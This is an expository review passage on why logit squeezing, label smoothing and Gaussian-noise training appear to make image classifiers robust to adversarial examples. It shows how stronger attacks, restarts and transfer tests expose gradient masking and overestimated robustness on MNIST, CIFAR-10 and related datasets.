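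On CIFAR-10, whether logit squeezing or adversarial training was more robust depended on the attack. Squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy under the short, ten-step attack, compared with 16.0% for adversarial training, but only 1.7% under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7%. Squeezing was also far more accurate on clean images. CLP kept only 2.8% accuracy even under the short attack, and its clean accuracy was 9 points below that of an ordinarily trained network.

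The Tiny ImageNet attacks targeted a random class. A normally trained network had 3.9% accuracy under the short attack and 0.4% under the strongest. The apparent gain from the penalties therefore shrank from more than 8 percentage points to less than half a point, or three or four of the 1,000 test images. When the attack targeted the least likely class, networks trained with either penalty had 0.0% accuracy.

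### Why the short attack failed

Gradients round to zero when logits are very large, so small logits cannot by themselves explain the high scores under the short attack. The explanation must be the shape of the loss surface.

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss surface by moving an image along two random directions, each a vector of +1s and −1s, and computing the cross-entropy loss at every point of the resulting plane. On MNIST, the plane reached 38.25/255 in each direction, half the perturbation limit. The CLP network's loss had many local maxima around the first eight test images. PGD can get stuck on one of these low peaks, as in the one-pixel example. The CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing had such peaks around some of the images.

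A plane through two random directions is a tiny sample of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, which has one dimension per pixel. The plots are also an unreliable guide to robustness, as with the MNIST network trained with ALP. They can suggest why an attack might fail, but a better attack is needed to confirm that the attack failed.

Mosbach and colleagues looked for a better attack by running PGD on MNIST over a grid of step sizes and numbers of steps. The usual settings were a poor choice because, as in the original ImageNet attack on ALP, the steps were too short for the attack to cross the allowed range. A pixel would need 60 steps to cross it, and the attack took only 40. A step of 50/255 covers about two-thirds of the distance to the limit, so the attack can jump over small peaks in the loss that would trap it with shorter steps. Using this step size and increasing the number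 of steps to 200 reduced the squeezed network's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0% without any restarts.

The remaining drop, to 5.0%, came from restarts. To see why restarts mattered so much, Mosbach and colleagues attacked the CLP network on single images from 10,000 random starts and plotted a histogram of the final losses. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), about 2.30. Above this value, the correct class has a probability below 0.1. The other nine classes then share more than 0.9, so at least one of them has a probability above 0.1 and the network must be wrong. The network can also misclassify an image at a lower loss.

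For some images, only a few starting points led the attack to an adversarial example. If 1% of starts succeed on an image, a single start fails 99% of the time and 100 starts all fail 37% of the time, but 10,000 starts are practically certain to include a success. At a success rate of one in 10,000, all 10,000 starts would still fail 37% of the time. The last few per cent of accuracy may therefore include images with adversarial examples that the attack failed to find.

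### Attacks without gradients

A single run of SPSA left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy and the CLP network with 44.8%, so anyone who relied on that attack alone would have concluded that both networks were fairly robust. This happened even though SPSA should be a good check for gradient masking, since it estimates slopes from pairs of random probes instead of using the network's own gradients.

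SPSA still follows its estimated slope from one starting point. If a local maximum is wide compared with the probing distance, SPSA can get stuck on it as PGD does. Mosbach and colleagues therefore include SPSA among the attacks that local maxima hinder.

The SPSA results pointed to a problem with the short PGD attack. SPSA reduced the squeezed network's accuracy by 16.5 points more than PGD did, even though PGD had access to the exact gradient. On the adversarially trained network, the difference was 2.3 points. SPSA's use of 200 steps against PGD's 40 may explain part of both differences, but an attack with less information should not normally do better by as much as 16.5 points. Even so, the squeezed network's accuracy under SPSA was still about eleven times the accuracy that remained after 10,000 restarts.

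*Square Attack* (2019) introduces a random search that did much better and later became part of AutoAttack. The search starts with a perturbation of vertical stripes, then changes it in randomly placed squares, keeping the changes that lower the margin. It doesn't use gradients, so a small peak in the loss hinders it less. The paper tests it on the networks that Mosbach and colleagues had published, with one run of at most 20,000 queries per image, alongside two other attacks that use only the network's outputs.

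| Network | PGD with restarts | Square Attack | Bandits | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CLP | 4.1% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% |
| MNIST, squeezing | 5.0% | 2.6% | 37.3% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CLP | 0.0% | 0.2% | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 1.7% | 7.2% | 27.7% | 13.2% |

The squeezed MNIST network's accuracy under the three gradient-free attacks was 2.6%, 37.3% and 65.7%. Gradient-free attacks therefore vary widely in strength, and resisting one of them is poor evidence of robustness. The 2.6% is also lower than the accuracy under PGD with 10,000 restarts, so even that computationally intensive attack missed some adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, however, PGD with restarts was the stronger attack on the squeezed network, so neither method is safe to use alone.

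### What the retrained networks can settle

Under the same 40-step attack, Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed MNIST network had 70.6% accuracy, almost 16 points below the 86.4% in the original paper. Shafahi and colleagues' best squeezed MNIST network reached 79.1% under a 40-step attack. Differences in the penalty weight, the noise or the length of training could explain the gap. The original networks may have been somewhat better than the copies, but nobody can verify the 86.4% directly without them. Engstrom and colleagues faced the same obstacle with ALP. The *Square Attack* results do not resolve this, because they concern the same retrained networks.

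Even so, the re-test removes most of the reason to believe the original figure. It shows that squeezing with noise can produce 70.6% accuracy under the original attack in a network whose robust accuracy is at most 2.6%. The original network could be substantially robust only if its extra 16 points reflected a different kind of network rather than slightly better tuning. The case against the SVHN result is less direct, because Mosbach and colleagues did not test that dataset. The doubt about CLP's 39.1% there rests on CLP's failure on three other datasets.

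Later papers largely treat the unreliability of logit squeezing as settled. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) lists it among the methods that earlier analyses found unreliable because they lead to overestimated robustness. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) is more cautious. It reports the criticism that such gains may be due to obfuscated gradients, and proposes another regulariser that acts on the logits.

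Penalties on logit variance are still in use. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) starts with a training method that masks parts of the input and needs no adversarial examples. With masking alone, the model strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy under a version of PGD that uses the difference of logits ratio. Adding a logit-variance penalty and a term that keeps the outputs consistent between views of an image raised accuracy under attack to nearly that of an adversarially trained baseline (42.27%). Because the two terms were added together, the result does not isolate the effect of the variance penalty.

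## Label smoothing without adversarial examples

Label smoothing changes the labels to keep the gaps between logits small, whereas logit squeezing adds a penalty to the loss to keep the logits themselves small. Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing to improve the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier, and it later became common in image classification, speech recognition and machine translation. Between 2016 and 2019, several papers reported that it also gave some protection against adversarial examples.

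### The smoothed target and the optimal margin

Ordinary training uses a one-hot target, with probability 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing mixes this target with a uniform distribution. With K classes and a smoothing factor a between 0 and 1, the target for class k is

q_k = (1 − a) · y_k + a/K

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With ten classes and a = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each wrong class 0.01. At a = 0.9 the figures are 0.19 and 0.09, so the target barely favours the correct class.

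The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's probabilities, −Σ_k q_k log p_k. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite it in terms of the gaps M_i = z_y − z_i between the correct logit and each wrong one. The margin is the smallest of these gaps. The loss becomes

L = (a/K) Σ_{i≠y} M_i + log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−M_i))

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the gaps widen. The first term rises as they widen. The derivative with respect to one gap is

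∂L/∂M_i = a/K − p_i

With one-hot labels a is zero and the derivative is −p_i, which is always negative. Widening a gap then always lowers the loss, by less and less, and training pushes the margin up without limit. With smoothing, the derivative reaches zero when p_i = a/K, that is, when the network's probabilities equal the target. All the gaps then have the same size, which is also the optimal margin:

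M* = log(p_y / p_i) = log((1 − a + a/K) / (a/K)) = log(1 + K(1 − a)/a)

For ten classes, the optimal margin is about 4.5 at a = 0.1, 2.4 at a = 0.5 and 0.75 at a = 0.9. Trained networks come close to these margins. Fu and colleagues found logits between about −0.55 and 4.5 at a = 0.1 and between −0.08 and 0.7 at a = 0.9. Without smoothing, the logits ranged from −5 to 15.

The optimal margin also grows with the number of classes. At a = 0.9, it is 0.75 for ten classes and 4.7 for ImageNet's thousand classes, so the same smoothing factor limits the margin much less on ImageNet.

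The label smoothing loss depends only on the differences between logits. As Kannan and colleagues noted, label smoothing therefore permits very large logits as long as the resulting probabilities are smooth, unlike logit squeezing. But with either method, a network can reach the optimum just by scaling down its last layer, which adds no robustness.

### Early claims and three new variants

Warde-Farley and Goodfellow tested label smoothing as a defence in a 2016 book chapter. According to *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), they found that it partly resisted FGSM. In the distillation paper's own tests, softened labels gave smaller gains than defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. To reconcile the two results, the paper suggested that smoothing might stop attacks that need little computation,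 such as FGSM, but not the stronger iterative ones.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, made a broader claim. They take a probability s away from the correct class and distribute it over other classes according to some distribution q′. They then show that training on the new target is equivalent to minimising

cross-entropy + s · (z_y − Σ_k q′_k z_k)

The added term is the gap between the correct logit and a weighted average of the logits, so every choice of q′ squeezes some gap. Standard smoothing spreads s equally over the wrong classes. (This s equals a(1 − 1/K) in the notation above, or 0.9a for ten classes.) Goibert and Dohmatob proposed three alternatives:

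| Variant | Where the probability s goes | Gap that the penalty reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Equally to all wrong classes | Correct logit minus the average wrong logit |
| Adversarial | To the class with the lowest logit | Correct logit minus the lowest logit |
| Boltzmann | Mostly to wrong classes with low logits | Between the standard and adversarial versions |
| Second-best | To the wrong class with the highest logit | The margin itself |

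"Adversarial" here describes the labels. Among all targets that give the correct class a probability of at least 1 − s, the method uses the one with the highest loss for the current network. It never alters the image.

They use both theory and experiments to argue that smoothing helps. The theory uses a linear classifier on Gaussian data, for which the worst perturbation can be calculated exactly. The most robust linear classifier ignores any feature whose class averages lie within ε of zero, because an attacker can cancel it. Adversarial label smoothing shifted weight towards the more informative features. For small s, it was more accurate under attack than the Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate classifier on clean data. This gain is real, since no stronger attack exists. But a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere and so cannot mask it, which makes the example a poor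 guide to deep networks.

They argued that in deep networks, smoothing brings the gradients of the different logits closer together, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation. By the linear estimate, however, the perturbation needed is the margin divided by the size of that gradient difference, and smoothing also reduces the margin, which lowers the perturbation needed. They also argued that smoothing penalises badly misclassified images more heavily, which would push the decision boundary away from the data. Their formula implies the opposite for standard smoothing, because when the correct logit is below the average of the wrong logits, the added term is negative and lowers the loss.

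In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, label smoothing generally did better than ordinary training and was often competitive with adversarial training. For example, SVHN networks were attacked with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, with perturbations limited to 0.05 of the pixel range. Adversarial label smoothing at s = 0.4 kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 11.7% for ordinary training and 41.9% for adversarial training.

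The results at larger limits cast doubt on these figures. When the limit rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the accuracy of the adversarially trained SVHN network fell from 41.9% to 1.4%, while the smoothed network's fell only from 47.0% to 43.5%. On MNIST, a network with standard smoothing of just 0.005 kept 81.7% at a limit of 0.2 and 81.5% at 0.4. A larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does and many more, so an attack that gains almost nothing from the increase has probably got stuck in its search for adversarial examples.

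Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledged a similar problem with their use of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Under this attack, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 ResNet was 1.5% with ordinary training and 23.1% with Boltzmann smoothing. They explained in a footnote that they had run too few iterations on this network and the SVHN one, and that more iterations would have broken the models.

### High accuracy on CIFAR-10, but not elsewhere

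Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with a perturbation limit of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. Label smoothing of only s = 0.01 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy under PGD rose more gradually as they strengthened the smoothing, and exceeded 40% when the attack used ten steps.

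They then repeated the test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of the same kind of image, and on SVHN with a limit of 12/255:

| Dataset | Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 86.9% | 54.7% | 49.4% | 41.7% | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 75.8% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 55.0% | 11.5% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
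| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 50.2% | 26.2% | 27.2% | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| SVHN | Label smoothing | 97.0% | 50.8% | 15.1% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 50.5% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 38.0% |

Label smoothing matched or beat adversarial training against FGSM on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its accuracy fell with each increase in the number of PGD steps, while the accuracy of adversarial training levelled off. Under a 1,000-step attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 7.2% for the smoothed network and 45.2% for the adversarially trained one. Under SPSA, tested on a sample of 1,000 images, the figures were 8.9% and 45.4% respectively. Summers and Dinneen concluded that smoothing provides only mild robustness in the worst case but makes the attacker's optimisation problem much harder.

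Kannan and colleagues found that even a short PGD attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-101 with label smoothing to 1.6% on ImageNet, with the correct class among the top five for 10.0% of images. The weaker effect on ImageNet is consistent with the larger optimal margin that comes with more classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because smoothing also failed on SVHN, which has only ten classes.

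Other researchers found that label smoothing reduced robustness. Summers and Dinneen cite an ImageNet experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which a small amount of smoothing lowered robustness by roughly 1%. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, lists reduced robustness to adversarial attacks among the effects that earlier researchers reported.

### The 75% network under stronger attacks

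Fu and colleagues reported the highest accuracy under attack for label smoothing, in a study of whether such figures reflect real robustness. They trained WideResNet-34-10 networks, a large standard design, on CIFAR-10 with different smoothing factors (a) and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. Accuracy under attack became substantial above a = 0.3 and peaked at a = 0.9. Smoothing at a = 0.9 raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.44% to 94.74%. On CIFAR-100, the same design reached 34.23% under PGD. That is far above Summers and Dinneen's result, perhaps because of the larger network or the stronger smoothing.

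Fu and colleagues then compared the CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one under eight attacks:

| Attack | Steps and restarts | Adversarial training | Label smoothing, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 step | 56.88% | 67.17% |
| PGD | 10 steps | 52.32% | 64.01% |
| PGD | 20 steps | 51.24% | 74.83% |
| PGD | 40 steps | 51.14% | 73.15% |
| PGD with the margin loss | 20 steps | 50.73% | 74.10% |
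| Multi-targeted | 20 steps, 18 restarts | 50.34% | 25.02% |
| APGD-CE | 100 steps, 1 restart | 49.35% | 6.86% |
| Output-diversified starts (ODI) | 20 steps, 20 restarts | 49.13% | 0.15% |

Label smoothing does much better than adversarial training against the first five attacks but worse against the last three. The multi-targeted attack aims at a different wrong class on each restart. ODI first moves the image to vary its logits, then runs PGD from there. Fu and colleagues label the 6.86% "AA", for AutoAttack, but they ran only APGD-CE, the part of AutoAttack that runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Running all of AutoAttack could not have given a higher accuracy.

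In the PGD rows, the smoothed network's accuracy rises by about ten points when the attack takes forty steps instead of ten, which is already a warning sign. Fu and colleagues shortened the steps as they added more, so that the total distance an attack could travel stayed at twice the perturbation limit. Forty steps therefore follow the gradient more closely than ten but reach no further. This made little difference on the adversarially trained network. The rise on the smoothed network means that following the gradient more closely led the attack to inputs that fooled the network less often.

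The attack's starting point mattered even more. The multi-targeted attack and ODI used similar numbers of restarts, the same number and size of steps, and losses based on the margin. The multi-targeted attack, which started from random points, left the smoothed network with 25.02% accuracy, while ODI left it with 0.15%. The starting point also mattered for the original Carlini–Wagner attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, here to 140/255, and can begin its search outside the allowed region. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when this attack started from the image itself and 8.49% when it started from a black image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 43.14% and 42.12%, respectively.

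Fu and colleagues also wrote their own attack, which replaces each pixel with an unrestricted variable so the search never has to project back to the limit. Larger steps made the attack much more effective against the smoothed network. That network's accuracy kept falling as they added steps, long after the attack on the adversarially trained networks had converged.

### Transferred examples that the white-box attack missed

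The plainest evidence of gradient masking needs no new attack. Fu and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinarily trained network and showed them to the other models:

| Attack on the ordinary network | Adversarial training | Label smoothing, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.75% | 50.31% |
| PGD | 85.15% | 8.15% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 85.19% | 9.23% |

A white-box attacker could in principle find every image that a transfer attacker finds, so accuracy should be lower under the white-box attack. This holds for the adversarially trained network, which has 85.15% accuracy under transferred PGD and about 51% under white-box PGD. The order is reversed for the smoothed network, which has 8.15% accuracy under transfer and 74.83% under 20-step white-box PGD. The masked network that Tramèr and colleagues studied showed the same reversal.

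At most 8.15% of the test images survived the transferred attack, so for at least 66.7% of the test images, an adversarial example existed within the limit but the white-box attack missed it. The white-box attack failed on these images because the smoothed network's own gradients did not lead to the adversarial examples. The ordinary network's gradients led to examples that fooled both networks, which suggests that smoothing left most of the original weaknesses in place and mainly made them harder to find using the smoothed network's gradients.

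Summers and Dinneen obtained a very different transfer result. Their smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy on ten-step PGD examples made from an ordinary network, so they recommended smoothing as a black-box defence. But the source network was a weak choice for a transfer attack, since even a second ordinary network kept 26.8% accuracy on its examples. The two experiments also used different architectures and possibly different smoothing strengths. The smoothed network's accuracy fell to 7.2% under white-box PGD with 1,000 steps, so its accuracy under the transfer attack did not show that it was robust.

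In *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021) used black-box attacks to check for obfuscated gradients and combined this check with a measure based on the curvature of the loss surface, which is small around a robust model. By their measure, some false defences performed up to 32% worse than earlier metrics had indicated. They also concluded that smoothing with Gaussian noise does not increase robustness.

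Fu and colleagues still thought smoothing worth trying for quickly adding a low level of defence, because it takes little computation and preserves clean accuracy. Their transfer result weakens this advice, because an attacker who doesn't know the network's weights would probably try transferred examples first, and the network's accuracy on those was 8.15%.

### Why the gradient misleads the attack

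As with logit squeezing, the logits are too small for rounding to explain the failure, which leaves the question of why the gradient points in the wrong direction.

Fu and colleagues illustrate one possibility with a network that has a single input. They draw the correct logit and one wrong logit as curves, and the decision boundary lies wherever the two cross. In their drawing, smoothing compresses both curves and moves the crossing points further apart, so fewer of them fall within the perturbation limit. An attack that moves the input in whichever direction lowers the correct logit can then reach that limit without meeting a crossing, even if one lies in the other direction.

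This shows how an attack can fail, but it's a weak explanation of what smoothing does. If smoothing compresses both curves by the same factor, they still cross at the same points, so the boundaries move only if smoothing changes the two curves differently. Moving the boundaries out of reach would also give real robustness, but ODI found an adversarial example for nearly every image, so nearly every image still had a boundary within reach in at least one direction.

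Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer a more specific explanation. An attacker using the margin loss tries to raise the largest wrong logit and lower the correct one, so the gradient is the sum of ∇z_max and −∇z_y. When these terms point in opposite directions, the larger one sets the direction of the attack. In their one-dimensional example, the attacker may move the input by up to 2 in either direction. The correct logit falls steeply to the right, so the attack moves to +2, where the input is still classified correctly. The wrong logit rises to the left, and the attack misses the adversarial region at −2.

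Label smoothing could produce this imbalance because it trains the network to give every wrong class the same logit. Ma and colleagues argue that this flattens those logits around each image and shrinks their gradients, so that the correct class's gradient dominates. To measure the effect, they take only the pixels where the two terms conflict, sum the gradient separately over the pixels where each term outweighs the other, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. Adding smoothing of 0.5 to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network raised this ratio sharply.

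Their margin decomposition attack is based on this diagnosis. For the first 20 steps it uses only one of the margin's two terms, switching terms at each restart. It uses the full margin for the remaining 80 steps. Label smoothing raised the network's accuracy from 26.41% to 48.09% under FGSM and from 0% to 10.86% under PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. Under margin decomposition, accuracy was 0% with or without smoothing.

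That result proves the 10.86% was spurious, but not that imbalance caused it. The new attack also starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit and gradually shortens them, and Fu and colleagues found that larger steps alone cause much of the drop in accuracy. The imbalance ratio also predicts robustness poorly across defences. Ma and colleagues report that one defence had a higher ratio than two others but was more robust than either.

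Fu and colleagues considered the explanation by imbalanced gradients too absolute. In their tests, changing the starting point had a larger effect than changing the loss, and replacing the cross-entropy with the margin loss made almost no difference (74.83% against 74.10%). The two views may be compatible. The imbalance varies from point to point and can shrink within a few steps of an attack, so the two terms may be better balanced at a different starting point. Ma and colleagues themselves describe the first stage of their attack as a search for a good starting point.

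The smoothed target may mislead an attack in a simpler way as well. At the optimum for a = 0.9, the gradient of the attacker's cross-entropy is

−0.81 ∇z_y + 0.09 Σ_{i≠y} ∇z_i

All nine wrong classes have equal weight, so the attack pushes up all their logits at once, although raising one would be enough. The margin loss concentrates on one class, but the wrong logits start out almost tied, and the largest may be hard to push past the correct class. Targeting each class in turn avoids both problems, which could be partly why the multi-targeted attack cut accuracy to 25.02%. Its 18 restarts must have helped too, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

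*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), which studies smoothing mainly within adversarial training, attributes the masking to a loss surface that is smooth only in a small neighbourhood of the training data. An attack starting near the image would then have little information about the surface further out. This is consistent with the strong effect of larger steps and distant starting points, but Fu and colleagues conceded that they had not found why label smoothing changes a network in this way.

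## Strong smoothing or squeezing combined with Gaussian noise

Shafahi and colleagues suggested that label smoothing or logit squeezing might replace adversarial training altogether. They applied both penalties far more heavily than usual and added Gaussian noise to the training images, but used no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, some of the resulting networks beat Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under the usual 20-step attack. Shafahi and colleagues' proposed mechanism starts from an estimate of how large a perturbation an attacker needs.

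### The logit gap and the gradient gap

Take an image x of class y and some wrong class j. To a first approximation, a small perturbation δ changes each logit by δ · ∇_x z, so the network prefers j to y when

z_y + δ · ∇_x z_y < z_j + δ · ∇_x z_j

which rearranges to

z_y − z_j < −δ · (∇_x z_y − ∇_x z_j)

By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, a perturbation within ε can raise the right-hand side to at most ε times the L1 norm of the gradient difference, the sum of its absolute values. The attack therefore needs a limit of at least

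ε_L = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇_x z_y − ∇_x z_j‖₁

The numerator is the logit gap and the denominator is the gradient gap. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a logit gap of 6 and a gradient gap of 300 give ε_L = 0.02, or about 5/255, so an attack with a limit of 8/255 should succeed.

A network can raise this ratio by widening the logit gap or shrinking the gradients. It can also align the gradients of different logits, so a perturbation that lowers the correct logit also lowers the wrong ones.

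To test the estimate, Shafahi and colleagues counted the images for which ε_L exceeded the limit. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, they predicted 54.97% accuracy and measured 56.22% under FGSM, a one-step attack. This close match is weak evidence for the estimate, because FGSM also assumes that the gradient stays constant. Under 20 steps of PGD, the same network's accuracy was 45.84%. On MNIST, where the limit of 0.3 is much too large for a straight-line approximation, they predicted 56.73% for an adversarially trained network and measured 95.25%.

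### Why small logits are not enough

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows the logit gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It shrinks the gradient gap by much more, so the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap rises. Their explanation for the smaller logits is that a network makes more mistakes on adversarial images, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so lower confidence reduces the training loss. Stronger training attacks shrank the logits further.

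They suspected from this that the two gaps are linked, and asked whether penalising the logits would also shrink the gradients. It can, but the ratio of the two gaps might not improve. For example, halving all of a network's logits reduces a logit gap of 6 to 3 and a gradient gap of 300 to 150, so their ratio, ε_L, is still 0.02. Small logits may accompany robustness in adversarially trained networks without causing it.

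Their own MNIST measurements fit the scale argument. Label smoothing without noise shrank the gradient gap, but the logit gap collapsed too, and estimated robustness fell slightly.

Networks trained with strong smoothing or squeezing and noise also resemble adversarially trained ones in their number of inactive neurons, but this number is a poor guide to robustness. In the adversarially trained MNIST network, about 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the layer before the logits were effectively inactive, whereas ordinary training left all of them active on at least some images. Smoothing or squeezing with noise also deactivated roughly 400, yet the squeezed networks with those settings reached at most 72.44% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 93.20% for adversarial training.

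Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, examined the supposed benefit of small logits through the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. A network has a finite Lipschitz constant if some number C satisfies

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖∞ ≤ C · ‖x − x′‖∞

for every pair of images. No perturbation within ε can then move a logit by more than Cε, or the difference between two logits by more than 2Cε. An image is provably safe if its margin exceeds 2Cε.

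Their theorems assume a network flexible enough to give each training image whichever logits minimise its loss. With one-hot labels, at least one of those logits is infinite. Images of different classes then have logits infinitely far apart, although their pixel values differ by at most 1, so no finite C exists. Label smoothing and logit squeezing both make the optimal logits finite. With a squeezing penalty of (λ/2)‖z‖², the optimal logit for the correct class lies between 0 and 1/λ, and those for the other classes lie between −1/λ and 0.

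Finite logits are therefore necessary for a finite Lipschitz constant C, but they do not guarantee one. A small C helps only if it is small relative to the margin, since rescaling the logits changes both by the same factor.

Kanai and colleagues also tried bounding the logits directly. They replaced the network's last outputs u, the "pre-logits", with γ tanh(u), which kept the logits between −γ and γ. They proved that training then pushes the pre-logits towards infinity. In their experiment, they attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 4/255, using γ between 0.1 and 1.2. The logits were small, but networks with large pre-logits remained vulnerable. This is unsurprising because tanh always increases with its input, so the class with the largest pre-logit also has the largest logit, and the bound doesn't change a given network's predictions.

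The same experiment also provides some opposing evidence. Across many strengths of smoothing and squeezing, accuracy under attack was close to zero when the average length of the logit vector exceeded about seven, but it was higher for some networks with a shorter average length. Kanai and colleagues designed a replacement for tanh that peaks and then falls slightly, which keeps the pre-logits finite too. It outperformed squeezing under this attack.

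The gain disappeared under a stronger attack, a targeted version of PGD from AutoAttack with five restarts at 8/255. Two CIFAR-10 architectures trained without adversarial examples had 0.0% accuracy with squeezing, with smoothing and with the new function, even after each penalty was tuned for this attack. All three methods had reduced the norms of the convolution layers in the smaller network, a rough proxy for its Lipschitz constant, but this brought no measurable robustness at this perturbation limit.

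With 5,000 queries per image, the gradient-free *Square Attack* left the squeezed and smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with 20% to 38% accuracy. Kanai and colleagues took this as a sign that the penalties do more than obscure gradients, but the targeted result weakens that interpretation for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, some of the gain remained under the targeted attack at a perturbation limit of 0.15, half the usual one. The smaller of their two networks kept 61.7% accuracy with smoothing, compared with 44.2% with ordinary training.

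However, none of these networks were trained with Gaussian noise. Kanai and colleagues instead combined the penalties with adversarial training, because they considered adversarial perturbations the worst noise a network can encounter. Their results are evidence against small logits as a defence, but they don't establish whether combining small logits with Gaussian noise would work.

### What the noise contributes

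Without noise, Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST networks with smoothing factors of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95 had 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD, as did the squeezed network. The squeezed network is a weak comparison because it classified only 64.14% of clean images correctly. Adding noise changed the results, as the table shows. There, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, and all the networks trained for 400,000 iterations. The transfer attacks used adversarial examples made on an ordinary network.

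| Noise σ | Noise alone, white-box PGD | Noise and smoothing of 0.2, white-box PGD | Noise alone, transferred PGD | Noise and smoothing of 0.2, transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.90% | 70.97% | 80.67% | 85.38% |
| 0.5 | 11.75% | 76.81% | 89.71% | 89.50% |
| 0.7 | 13.68% | 66.34% | 89.14% | 88.60% |

At the two higher noise levels, noise alone gives about 89% accuracy under transfer attacks, and adding smoothing does not improve it. The transfer results therefore provide no evidence that smoothing itself helps. Smoothing does raise accuracy under white-box PGD, but gradient masking can inflate that figure.

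With smoothing of 0.95 and noise of 0.3, longer training raised white-box accuracy from 60.70% after 100,000 iterations to 74.02% after 400,000 and 83.60% after two million. The last figure was the best white-box result on MNIST for a model trained without adversarial examples, but it was still almost ten points below adversarial training.

According to Shafahi and colleagues, the effect arises because noise spreads the training points into the space around the clean images, so the penalty also acts where an attacker searches.

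Some algebra makes this more precise. Suppose the logits change linearly near an image x, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The average squeezing penalty on the noisy image is then

E‖z(x + η)‖² = ‖z(x)‖² + σ² Σ_k ‖∇_x z_k(x)‖²

where the norms are Euclidean. The second term penalises the gradients themselves, which squeezing on clean images never does. The cross-entropy loss resists any collapse of the logit gap, so a network can do well by flattening its logits around each image while keeping them apart. That would raise ε_L.

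Label smoothing interacts with noise in a similar way. With two classes, let M be the logit gap and p the probability of the correct class. To second order, noise adds

(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖∇_x M‖²

to the average loss. Smoothing the labels doesn't alter this formula, because it adds only a term proportional to M, but it does hold p away from 1. A confident network with p = 0.999 has p(1 − p) of about 0.001, so the pressure on its gradients almost vanishes. At p = 0.6 the factor is 0.24, some 240 times larger. Noise alone would therefore do little once a network is confident, which may be why its white-box accuracy was so low.

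The measurements on MNIST are consistent with this account. Noise alone mostly widened the logit gap and slightly reduced the gradient gap. Noise with smoothing sharply shrank the gradients and aligned them, while noise with squeezing shrank the gradients and widened the logit gap. There is thus reason to expect some real robustness from combining noise with smoothing or squeezing, which neither method had by itself.

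Accuracy on noisy images doesn't show how robust a network is to attack, because random noise is a much weaker test. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, suppose the gradient of the margin has the same absolute size m in every value. By the linear argument, an attack at 8/255 lowers the margin by about 96m. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20/255 changes most values by more than the attack does, but its effects mostly cancel. The resulting change in the margin has a standard deviation of about 4.3m, roughly 1/22 of the attack's effect. A network can therefore classify nearly all noisy images correctly and still have adversarial examples near all of them.

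Randomised smoothing, a separate defence, uses Gaussian noise to prove robustness. It smooths the classifier's decisions over nearby images, not the training labels, by classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common class. If p is the true probability that a noisy copy is assigned that class, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the returned class, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Training on noisy images helps because it raises p.

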